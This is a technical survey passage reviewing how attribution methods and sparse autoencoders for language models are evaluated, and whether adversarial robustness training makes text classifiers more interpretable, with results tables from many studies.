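*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) tested attributions on grammar, where people largely agree on which words should matter. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular to agree with "consultant". An attribution passes if it scores "consultant" above "parents" when the model predicts a singular verb, and "parents" above "consultant" when the model wrongly predicts a plural one. A similar test used pronouns and the gender of the people they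 might refer to.

The choice of verb also depends on meaning, which could distort the test. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's final layer with one that predicts only singular or plural, or only masculine or feminine. They combined the numbers for each word with gradient times input, because the gradient norm had done much worse in preliminary tests. For a 16-layer transformer, the pass rates were:

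| Attribution | Number, real text | Number, constructed sentences | Gender, real text | Gender, constructed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Gradient times input | 55% | 72% | 67% | 78% |
| Integrated gradients | 73% | 85% | 83% | 81% |
| SmoothGrad | 84% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

On real text, gradient times input was barely better than chance at finding the noun that determines the verb's form. SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the embeddings, did best on all four datasets. If averaging improves a standard model's attributions this much, a robust model needs to beat a standard model with SmoothGrad, not just one with plain gradients.

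The grammar test mainly measures plausibility, so Ding and Koehn added two tests of faithfulness. One replaced nouns with others that kept the grammar the same, such as "nun" with "woman", and measured whether the attributions stayed similar. The other compared the transformer's attributions with those of a 4-layer model trained to imitate it. The correlations were 0.57 to 0.69 for SmoothGrad but only 0.10 to 0.29 for gradient times input. The second test assumes that the imitation works like the original, but two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

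The more plausible attribution method was not always the more faithful one. In an LSTM, an older type of language model, SmoothGrad passed the grammar test on constructed sentences 95% of the time, compared with 89% for integrated gradients. But when the nouns changed, SmoothGrad's attributions had a correlation of about 0.49 with the originals, compared with about 0.72 for integrated gradients.

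Small changes to a model also affected the results. In another older type of model, removing one layer by distillation raised the pass rate of integrated gradients on constructed number sentences from 80% to 98%. A difference between one standard and one robust model could therefore be ordinary variation between models, so a fair comparison needs several of each.

Text classifiers give a different ranking of the methods. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, compared four measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's performance drops when the highest-ranked tokens are missing, and sufficiency is how much it changes when only those tokens remain. The third measure, sensitivity, is the size of the smallest perturbation δ to the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens r that changes the prediction y:

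$$\epsilon_r=\min\lVert\delta_r\rVert \quad\text{such that}\quad f\big(e(x)+\delta_r\big)\neq y$$

The fourth, stability, is the correlation between the rankings before and after replacing words with synonyms that hardly change the model's output. For BERT, a widely used transformer, on film reviews, they found:

| Attribution | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
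|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.412 | 0.853 | −0.343 |
| Gradient norm | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.371 | 0.814 | 0.336 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.655 | 0.604 |

Here the gradient norm beat gradient times input on every measure, contrary to Ding and Koehn's preliminary result. On news articles, gradient times input was close to random on comprehensiveness and slightly worse than random on sufficiency.

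Methods also seem to do better on measures that resemble them. Occlusion, which blanks out one token at a time, did better than gradients when tokens were removed. The gradient norm, which measures the response to tiny changes, did better when the changes were small. Yin and colleagues also proposed scoring each token by how far a PGD attack moves its embedding. This method did best on sensitivity, which they measured with another PGD attack, but it also did best on stability, which doesn't use one.

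None of these measures was designed to compare two models. Robust training should increase the perturbation needed to change a prediction, whichever tokens the attack alters. A robust model's sensitivity score would then look worse even if its attributions ranked the tokens perfectly. Comparing each model's attributions with a random ranking for the same model would partly correct for this. Removal scores for adversarially trained text classifiers may also differ because the model reacts differently to missing words, rather than because its attributions are better or worse.

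### Correct gradients that mislead

A gradient can be mathematically correct and still give a misleading attribution. A classifier turns its logits zₖ into probabilities with the softmax function. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret argued in 2021 that adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves a model's output probabilities unchanged but changes the gradient of each logit from ∇zₖ to ∇zₖ + ∇g. Suppose the logit for "negative review" has a gradient norm of 2 at "dreadful" and 0.1 at "the". Adding a g with a gradient norm of 5 at "the" and 0 at "dreadful" would make the saliency map highlight "the", although the model would still give the same probabilities for every review.

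The gradient of a log-probability does not have this problem:

$$\nabla\log p_k=\nabla z_k-\sum_j p_j\nabla z_j$$

The shared term ∇g cancels, just as a class-independent background does in the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient. It also does not affect the gradient of the usual training loss or of the difference between two logits. Adversarial training with the usual loss therefore does not directly constrain g, and researchers who compare the logit gradients of a standard and a robust model may see a difference unrelated to the predictions.

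Gradients can mislead even when they are computed on probabilities. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to an output changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. Adversarial training penalises large changes in the loss, so it does little to remove such a small ripple. Averaging gradients over many points, as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients do, removes most of the ripple's effect. Gradients can also be manipulated deliberately in actual text models, as Junlin Wang and colleagues did in 2020.

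### Newer tests and methods for language models

Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found a flaw in two popular faithfulness scores for these models, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Both treat an attribution between 0 and 1 as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with that probability and otherwise replaces it with zeros, then measures how much of the original output distribution remains. Soft-NC removes tokens with that probability and measures how much the output changes.

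A method with higher attributions overall therefore keeps more of the text under Soft-NS, even if its ranking is no better. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Huang and Chan found:

| Attribution | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |

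Random attributions won because they kept about four times as many words. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise every attribution sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share π of the m tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, attributions of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 keep 1.11 tokens on average. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which have the same ranking but keep 1.7 tokens on average.

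With this correction, all three gradient methods beat random attributions on average at finding tokens that suffice for the output, in both Llama and Mistral. They did less well on the removal test, and on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, all three did worse than random in both models. Most methods beat random only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the models need a lot of context or because the attributions put the top tokens in the wrong order. The test also still replaces embeddings with zeros, which never happens with real text.

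Gradients look much better in a test from *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026). The test zeroed the 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with the highest attributions and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. It zeroed the same number of tokens for every method, so it avoids the flaw in Soft-NS. On passages where the last word depends on distant context, random attributions for Llama-3.2 1B scored −0.26 and gradient times input scored −1.28 (more negative is better).

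The two studies used different models, tasks and measures of change, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they show that anyone who claims gradients are faithful in language models needs to say which test they used.

Liu and colleagues also introduced three new attributions. Let y be the last activation vector before the output layer, and let Jₜ be the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of token t. Each attribution measures how strongly a small change to the token can move y in a chosen direction v:

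$$\text{influence}_t=\lVert v^{\top}J_t\rVert_2$$

In Semantic Scope, v is the output vector of one token, which makes the attribution the gradient norm of that token's logit. Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, because the length of y controls how confident the prediction is. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the whole output distribution most. That direction is the leading eigenvector of

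$$F=W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)W$$

where W is the output matrix and p is the vector of token probabilities.

Fisher Scope also avoids the logit-shift problem, unlike Semantic Scope. Adding the same linear function c·y to every logit changes W to W + 1cᵀ, where 1 is a vector of ones. Multiplying the matrix in brackets by 1 gives p − p = 0, so F stays the same.

The new methods significantly outperformed the best older one in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, using models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, but many of the gains were small. In the Llama example, Fisher Scope scored −1.32, only slightly better than gradient times input. Integrated gradients was clearly the best method in one case, translation with Gemma-3 4B. Liu and colleagues note that their methods still rely on a linear approximation of the network and do not show how it computes its answer.

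Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, tried to go beyond the linear approximation. Their attribution for token i is

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i)$$

Here Mᵢ estimates how much information flows from the token to the prediction through attention, Sᵢ measures the curvature of the log-probability around the token's embedding, and Iᵢ is the change in the output distribution when the token is masked. The constants β and γ are both 0.5 by default.

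They argue that curvature reveals influence where the gradient is close to zero, and give the flat region of log(1 + eᶻ) as an example. But the curvature there is also close to zero. At z = −10, the slope and the curvature are both about 0.000045. If z rises by 20, the change estimated from both is about 0.01, but the true change is 10. Masking the token could detect this effect, so the masking term may be more useful here than the curvature term.

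HETA scored far higher than its rivals, reaching a Soft-NC of 10.3 on one task where no other method exceeded 2.05. However, this comparison used the original Soft-NC and Soft-NS, so some of the lead may come from differences in how much text each method kept or removed. Pramanik and colleagues also subtracted the attribution on the irrelevant half of a text from the attribution on the relevant half. HETA's attributions are never negative, and the paper describes scaling them to add up to 1, so the difference should not exceed 1, but the reported values are between 4.25 and 5.10. The labels for relevant words came from two GPT models, although the paper sometimes calls these labels human annotations.

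Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid gradients altogether. They compare the probability of a response r given the full prompt with its probability when the token at position i is unknown:

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_t P(r\mid \text{prompt with } t \text{ at } i)\;P(t \text{ at } i\mid \text{rest of prompt})}$$

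The sum covers every token t in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns it in that position. For example, suppose the original token has a probability of 0.25 and leads to the response with probability 0.6. The only alternative has a probability of 0.75 and leads to the response with probability 0.1. The denominator is then 0.225, and the attribution is log(0.6/0.225) ≈ 0.98.

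This method never replaces an embedding with zeros and depends only on probabilities, so neither the logit shift nor a manipulated gradient can affect it. Its drawback is the computation needed to consider the whole vocabulary at each position. Shilpika and colleagues applied it to seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

In one prompt, Llama-3.2-1B gave a confused answer to a question about a text labelled "Passage". The second half of that word had a negative attribution, meaning the response would have been more likely, on average, with other tokens in its place. The model preferred the ending of "Sentence", and changing the label to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. This is evidence that the attribution can identify a word worth changing, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model, and the researchers don't claim it does.

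### Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study a model's internal features need similar checks on their tools. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They created 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

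When every feature was equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while three other types recovered almost none. One of the three found only 3 of the 3,200 features, even though all three explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, the best type recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them. If robust training changed how often features are active, an SAE might recover more of them for that reason alone.

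For real language models nobody knows the correct features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn less. One version kept the dictionary directions fixed at random values. Another kept the encoder weights random, so training could adjust only the threshold at which each feature becomes active and the direction it adds. A third let each dictionary direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. They trained the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and reported these headline scores:

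| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are not entirely random, because each still learns something from the activations. The third can move its directions considerably, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. The results therefore show only that a high score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses, not that trained SAEs learn nothing.

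*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes a related check in which researchers train SAEs on language models with random weights. In several settings, these SAEs had overall interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. The check is similar to the first test of Adebayo and colleagues, and the interpretability score fails it in those settings. The review also describes a case in which editing an activation changed a model's answer through a normally inactive pathway. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the feature in the same way when it isn't edited.

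Comparisons of SAEs on standard and robust models, such as Elimadi's with GPT-2, could use random baselines for both models to help show whether a difference comes from learned features.

Small changes to a text can also change its SAE reading a lot. Li and colleagues replaced or added a single token and compared which SAE features were active before and after. In Gemma2-9B, changes meant to disrupt the reading left only about 20 to 30% of the original features among the most active. Changes aimed at a particular feature could switch it off about 90% of the time. Even replacing one word with an ordinary synonym reduced the overlap between the features most active before and after by about 30%, although it did not switch the individual features they tracked on or off.

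To find out whether the model or the SAE caused the instability, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's own activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive. The disruptive changes raised the share of cases the classifiers missed by at most 4.5 percentage points, so the activations kept their broad meaning while the SAE readings changed. But these classifiers would not detect most changes in detail, so some of the instability may still come from the model. Likewise, a robust model's SAE readings could be steadier because its activations are steadier, even if the SAE describes them no more accurately.

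## Experiments on text classifiers trained to be robust

Between 2016 and 2023, several groups trained text classifiers to resist perturbations and checked whether this made them easier to interpret. Most of these models sort film reviews or other short texts into a few categories, and even the largest, relatives of BERT, are far smaller than current language models. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) takes a pessimistic view of robustness outside images, stating that robust features there need not match patterns people perceive and that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. The results for text classifiers are more mixed, partly because each group measured something different.

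### Perturbations that point towards words

Since a word cannot change by a tiny amount, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed word embeddings instead. Their attack takes one step along the gradient. If g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of word t, and g is the list of these gradients for the whole text, the embedding moves by

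$$r_t=\varepsilon\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

Training on these perturbations made the classifiers more accurate and improved the word embeddings. But *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) points out that Miyato and colleagues offered the method as a regulariser, not a defence. These improvements may therefore not come from robustness.

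A perturbed embedding usually matches no word, so it is hard to tell what the attack did to the text. Sato and colleagues restricted the attack to directions that lead to other words:

$$r_t=\sum_k \alpha_k\, d_k$$

Here d_k is a unit vector pointing from the word's embedding towards the embedding of word k, and the attack chooses the weights α_k. In practice, the attack used only about ten nearby words. A reader can interpret the perturbation as replacing the original word with the one that has the largest weight. The classifiers performed at least as well as before.

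In *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, Barham and Feizi (2019) objected that this reading can be wrong. The weights can be negative, so the attack may move a word away from its neighbour, and a mixture of several directions may not lead to any word. Their own attack keeps only the largest perturbations in a text and replaces each with its projection onto a single neighbour's direction. For example, suppose the raw perturbation is (0.3, 0.4) and the neighbours lie in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attack then moves the embedding by (0, 0.4), straight towards the second neighbour.

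Barham and Feizi measured how natural the perturbed reviews were using perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. The original film reviews had a perplexity of 117.93. The attack of Miyato and colleagues raised it by 4.60, that of Sato and colleagues by 5.93, and Barham and Feizi's by only 1.09. Some of this advantage is automatic, because their attack drops some perturbations and shortens the rest, which keeps the text closer to the original.

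These methods make the attack easier to read, but not necessarily the classifier, because the constraint would produce a list of words even for an untrained network. Tsipras and colleagues put no such constraint on their image gradients, so the outlines they saw gave information about the network. The equivalent for text would be unconstrained gradients that point towards sensible words more often in a robust classifier than in a standard one.

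### Agreement with human highlights

Researchers have also asked whether robust training helps a model pick out the words that people consider important. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes AT-BMC, a model that classifies a text and marks the words that justify the classification, known as the rationale. The model learned to mark rationales from texts in which people had highlighted them, including 1,200 film reviews.

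Its robustness training also had two parts. One added copies of the texts with different names, places and numbers, and the other perturbed the embeddings. A separate component taught the model to match the start of each highlighted passage with its end. Li and colleagues removed these parts in turn and measured token F1, which combines the share of marked words that people also highlighted with the share of people's highlights that the model found:

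| Version | Film reviews | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 50.6 | 57.3 |
| No altered texts | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| No embedding perturbations | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| No robustness training | 47.7 | 54.7 |
| No start-and-end matching | 47.4 | 55.7 |

Robustness training added almost three points on both tasks, well above the variation between runs. Every version learned from human highlights, so training on explanations cannot account for the whole difference. It may account for some of it, because the altered texts changed only words outside the highlights, which teaches the model that those words matter less. The embedding perturbations don't indicate which words matter, and removing only these perturbations lowered the score by about two points.

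It is less clear that the model was robust. Li and colleagues ran three attacks on 100 film reviews. One, which swaps words for synonyms, succeeded 96.7% of the time against ordinary BERT and 26.9% of the time against AT-BMC, whose accuracy under attack was 38%. The success rate normally covers only reviews that the model classified correctly before the attack, so AT-BMC's accuracy before the attack would be 38 / (1 − 0.269) = 52%. That is close to guessing and far below its 94% on the full test set. The other two attacks also imply 52%, while the same calculation for ordinary BERT gives 90%, as the paper reports. Something may have gone wrong in this test.

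The embedding perturbations also look very small. The reported radius is 0.00001, which is 0.001% of the length of a unit-length embedding, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues used 5 to 10%. Perturbations this small might smooth the model slightly without protecting it against real changes in wording.

The higher F1 means the rationales are more plausible, in that they better match the words people highlighted. It does not show that the classifier relied on those words, because the rationales come from a separate output.

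### Consistency between a text and its adversarial version

*Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) argues that a robust model should give the same answer to two similar texts for the same reasons. Its example is a positive film review and a copy in which an attack has replaced some words with synonyms. The model classifies both correctly, but integrated gradients highlight "clever" in the original and "cinema" in the copy. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't prevent this, because it rewards only the correct answer. A model that relies on "cinema" is likely to fail on some other review.

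Their alternative, called FLAT, learns an importance score φ between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary and multiplies the word's embedding by it. Training adds a penalty that pushes the scores of each replaced word x and its substitute x′ together:

$$\gamma\sum_{(x,\,x')}\lvert\phi_x-\phi_{x'}\rvert$$

Chen and Ji compared standard training, ordinary adversarial training and FLAT. They ranked the words of each text by integrated gradients before and after an attack, then measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if every pair of words keeps its order and 0 if only half of the pairs do. These are the results for BERT under TextFooler, a synonym attack, with standard training first, ordinary adversarial training second and FLAT third:

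| Dataset | Accuracy under attack | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review excerpts) | 4.7%, 5.6%, 12.4% | 0.35, 0.33, 0.44 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 3.8%, 23.3%, 28.4% | 0.38, 0.34, 0.46 |
| AG News (news topics) | 11.8%, 30.7%, 32.3% | 0.39, 0.25, 0.45 |
| TREC (types of question) | 37.6%, 40.0%, 55.0% | 0.44, 0.52, 0.58 |

On AG News, ordinary adversarial training more than doubled accuracy under attack, but the share of word pairs that kept their order fell from about 70% to 63%. Chen and Ji ran 32 such comparisons, covering four kinds of network, four datasets and two attacks. Ordinary adversarial training raised this share in 14, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in six. It did worse with transformers, where the share fell in nine of 16 comparisons and rose in four. FLAT raised the share in all 32 comparisons.

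FLAT's improvement comes from the part of its training that targets word importance, since ordinary adversarial training without that part has no consistent effect. Some of the improvement also follows from FLAT's design. Each word has the same importance score in every text, and that score directly multiplies the word's embedding, so synonyms with similar scores will tend to get similar attributions. This makes explanations more consistent but not necessarily more faithful.

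The comparison between standard and ordinary adversarial training is more useful here, because neither trains on explanations. But an attack usually has to change more words to fool a robust model, so a robust model's pairs of texts may be less alike to begin with, which would lower the agreement. Chen and Ji also ran each setting only once, so small differences in the results may be noise. With both of its extra terms switched off, FLAT should be nearly the same as ordinary adversarial training, but an LSTM trained that way had 8.4% accuracy under attack on SST-2, compared with 12.4% for the ordinary version.

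### Agreement between attention and gradients

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. Their networks give each word t an attention weight a_t and classify the text from a weighted sum of the word vectors h_t:

$$h=\sum_t a_t h_t$$

It is tempting to read the weights as the importance of each word, but earlier research had found that they often disagree with gradients. Kitada and Iyatomi perturbed the attention scores during training, before the network turns them into weights, and measured the correlation between the weights and gradient-based importance. One version of the attack also amplified the differences in attention between words. The results on four of their ten datasets were:

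| Training | SST | IMDB | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.652 | 0.788 | 0.822 | 0.764 |
| Adversarial, on embeddings | 0.647 | 0.838 | 0.813 | 0.812 |
| Random noise on attention | 0.531 | 0.628 | 0.792 | 0.569 |
| Adversarial, on attention | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Adversarial, on attention, with amplified differences | 0.876 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.818 |

Adversarial training on embeddings raised the correlation on eight of the ten datasets, and adversarial training on attention raised it on nine. The amplified version raised it on all ten. Random noise improved performance on every dataset but lowered the correlation on eight. Noise is also a regulariser, so its opposite effect here bears on whether interpretability is just a side effect of regularisation.

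A high correlation between attention weights and gradients is still only weak evidence of faithfulness, because the network's structure produces some of it. If the attention weights are held fixed, the derivative of h with respect to h_t is exactly a_t, so the gradient that reaches a word is already scaled by its attention weight. Two attributions can also agree and both be misleading. Kitada and Iyatomi measured task performance and correlation but not resistance to attacks, so they did not establish how robust the networks were.

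### Faithfulness scores based on removing words

In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) tested faithfulness more directly. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with a better training procedure, on texts in which an attack had replaced words with synonyms. This cut the attack's success rate against BERT on IMDB from 42.9% to 12.7%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews rose from 94.0% to 94.5%. Robustness to other attacks improved less. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB and only from 91.6% to 90.6% on the shorter Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

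They explained the predictions with LIME, which removes random words from a text many times and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. Then they deleted the ten highest-ranked words one after another and averaged the drop in the model's confidence:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{D_1+D_2+\dots+D_{10}}{11}$$

Here D_k is the drop after deleting the top k words, averaged over all texts. The divisor is 11 because the intact text also counts, with a drop of zero. A higher score means that the words LIME ranked highest mattered more to the model. Yoo and Qi also tried an attack whose replacement words come from a language model, and a control that paraphrases texts by translating them into German and back:

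| Model and training | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| BERT, synonym attack | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
| BERT, language-model attack | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 |
| BERT, back-translation | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 |
| RoBERTa, standard | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, synonym attack | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |
| RoBERTa, language-model attack | 0.09 | −0.12 | −1.13 |
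| RoBERTa, back-translation | −0.04 | 0.05 | −1.06 |

Training on the synonym attack raised the score in all six comparisons, though most of the gains were small. Training on the language-model attack lowered the score in five of six, even though it made the models more robust to that attack on every dataset. So greater robustness did not reliably raise the score.

The control results suggest a problem with the score. On Rotten Tomatoes, back-translation left BERT's accuracy almost unchanged, at 85.7% compared with 85.4%, but the score fell from 33.43 to 0.39. RoBERTa scored near or below zero on every dataset, though it was slightly more accurate than BERT. Yoo and Qi suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable.

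They also found that attacks moved BERT's summary vector for a text less after adversarial training. But they measured this on adversarial texts that had already fooled the standard model. Those texts were bound to move the standard model's vector a lot, so the comparison favours the robust model.

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, ran a larger study with a method called REGEX, which trains for robustness and on explanations at the same time. It uses two robustness methods. One penalises large input gradients, as Ross and Doshi-Velez did for images. The other is virtual adversarial training, which looks for the perturbation that changes the model's output most, whatever the correct label is, and trains the model to reduce that change:

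$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

The explanation training pushes the model's attention weights to match its integrated gradients, both on the full text and on a copy without the lowest-ranked 15% of tokens.

Li and colleagues tested REGEX on six datasets with five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input. They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness; higher scores are better for both. On Yelp reviews, REGEX raised the sufficiency of integrated gradients from 0.25 to 0.53 and that of DeepLift from 0.29 to 0.82. Most other scores rose too, but the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients fell on two of three sets of Amazon reviews, for instance from 0.29 to 0.19 for musical instruments. An attack that mainly changes names fooled the model trained with REGEX 3.2% of the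 time. This is a mild test of robustness, since the attack fooled even the standard model only 11.7% of the time.

Li and colleagues also ran two randomisation tests. In the first, they trained the same model from four different random starting points and compared the top 25% of tokens in each model's explanations. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. The average overlap rose from 0.36 with standard training to 0.49 with REGEX, while two random lists would overlap by about 0.14. In the second, they compared trained models with one whose output layers were untrained, and the overlap was about 0.20 for both kinds of training. Explanations should depend on what a model has learned and not on its random starting point, so overlap should be high in the first test and low in the second. But they used an attribution based on attention, which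 REGEX trains directly, so the explanation training may be responsible for the increase in the first test.

### The objection to masking scores

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, argue that scores based on removing words cannot show that one model is more interpretable than another. They ranked tokens by integrated gradients and masked them in order until the predicted class changed. If text k has n_k tokens and the class changes after C_k of them, the score over K texts is

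$$\text{Fidelity}=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C_k}{n_k}$$

One of their examples is the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a model rates as positive with 99% confidence. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers the confidence to 72%, but masking "The" and "and" as well raises it back to 95%. The class never changes, so the text gets the lowest possible score even though the attribution found the most important words.

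BERT and RoBERTa detected toxic comments on Wikipedia about equally well, but BERT's fidelity score was 30.4 and RoBERTa's was 11.8. The scores differ because masking text never changed RoBERTa's prediction on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment should not make it toxic. RoBERTa's low score here could even be a sign of robustness, because masking is a simple attack.

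Masked texts are also unlike anything in the training data. In short film reviews, masking two tokens moved the model's internal representation far from those of normal reviews. The representations of longer texts moved less per masked token, but changing the prediction usually required masking many more tokens. A model's behaviour on such inputs can depend on chance details of training, which would explain how back-translation could wipe out BERT's score in Yoo and Qi's experiment without affecting its accuracy.

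Crothers and colleagues also trained 32 classifiers on a mix of normal and attacked texts, using four attacks, four datasets and both models. They concluded that this had no consistent effect on fidelity. Their results on normal texts do show a pattern by dataset:

| Dataset | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49.1 | 45.4 to 49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0 to 49.2 |
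| Climate change tweets | 67.8 | 65.8 to 69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8 to 72.4 |
| Wikipedia toxic comments | 30.4 | 41.2 to 64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0 to 61.3 |
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 10.3 | 32.1 to 80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3 to 86.9 |

The scores barely changed on the first two datasets but rose for every model on the two toxicity datasets, in one case from 5.0 to 86.9. Explanations are unlikely to have improved that much on only one kind of task. The classifiers may instead have learned to treat garbled text as toxic, which would make a heavily masked comment change class sooner. Whether or not they did, the pattern supports the objection, because the score seems to depend on how a model handles damaged text.

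The objection applies to comparisons between models. Crothers and colleagues still consider these scores useful for comparing attribution methods on the same model.

### Which results survive the objection

Yoo and Qi's gains do not show that robust training makes classifiers easier to interpret. They are mostly small, they were not compared with a random ranking, and the same score varies far more between equally accurate models.

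Li and colleagues scored random rankings for each model, which allows a partial correction. On the musical instruments dataset, REGEX raised the sufficiency of integrated gradients from 0.17 to 0.58 and that of random rankings from 0.16 to 0.52, so almost all of the gain came from the model handling fragments of text better. Integrated gradients' lead over random rankings grew by about 0.15 on each of the three sets of film and Yelp reviews. On the Amazon reviews it grew by at most 0.07, and on one of those datasets it disappeared. DeepLift's lead grew on all six datasets, from at most 0.06 with standard training to between 0.16 and 0.47 with REGEX.

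The same correction helps separate robustness from training on explanations. Li and colleagues trained versions of REGEX without some of its parts on SST. With the random score subtracted from each result, the leads are:

| Training | Integrated gradients, sufficiency | Integrated gradients, comprehensiveness | DeepLift, sufficiency | DeepLift, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
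| Explanations only | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Explanations and gradient penalty | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Explanations and virtual adversarial training | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both robustness methods, no explanations | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Full REGEX | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Training on explanations alone made almost no difference, while the two robustness methods produced most of the gain without it. For integrated gradients, virtual adversarial training seems to matter most. The correction also explains why Li and colleagues found lower sufficiency with one robustness method than with none, a result that puzzled them. Random rankings also scored lower in the versions with one method, and the lead over random rankings did not shrink.

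This is the best evidence from text classifiers that robustness itself improves attributions, but it comes from one dataset. The version with only the robustness methods was also less accurate, with an F1 score of 85.2 compared with 90.1 for standard training, and it varied more between runs. Subtracting the random score also does not remove every difference between models. A model whose confidence reacts more strongly to missing words can have a larger lead over the random score even if its ranking of words is no better.

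A test that trains a second classifier on only the highest-ranked words, much like Keep and Retrain for images, avoids more of the problem. With DeepLift's rankings, REGEX raised the second classifier's F1 score on all six datasets, but only by 0.4 to 3.5 points. With integrated gradients, the score rose on two datasets and fell on four. The improvement is therefore much smaller than it appears from the sufficiency scores, and it depends on the attribution method. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025), which cites REGEX, also combines robustness with training on attributions.

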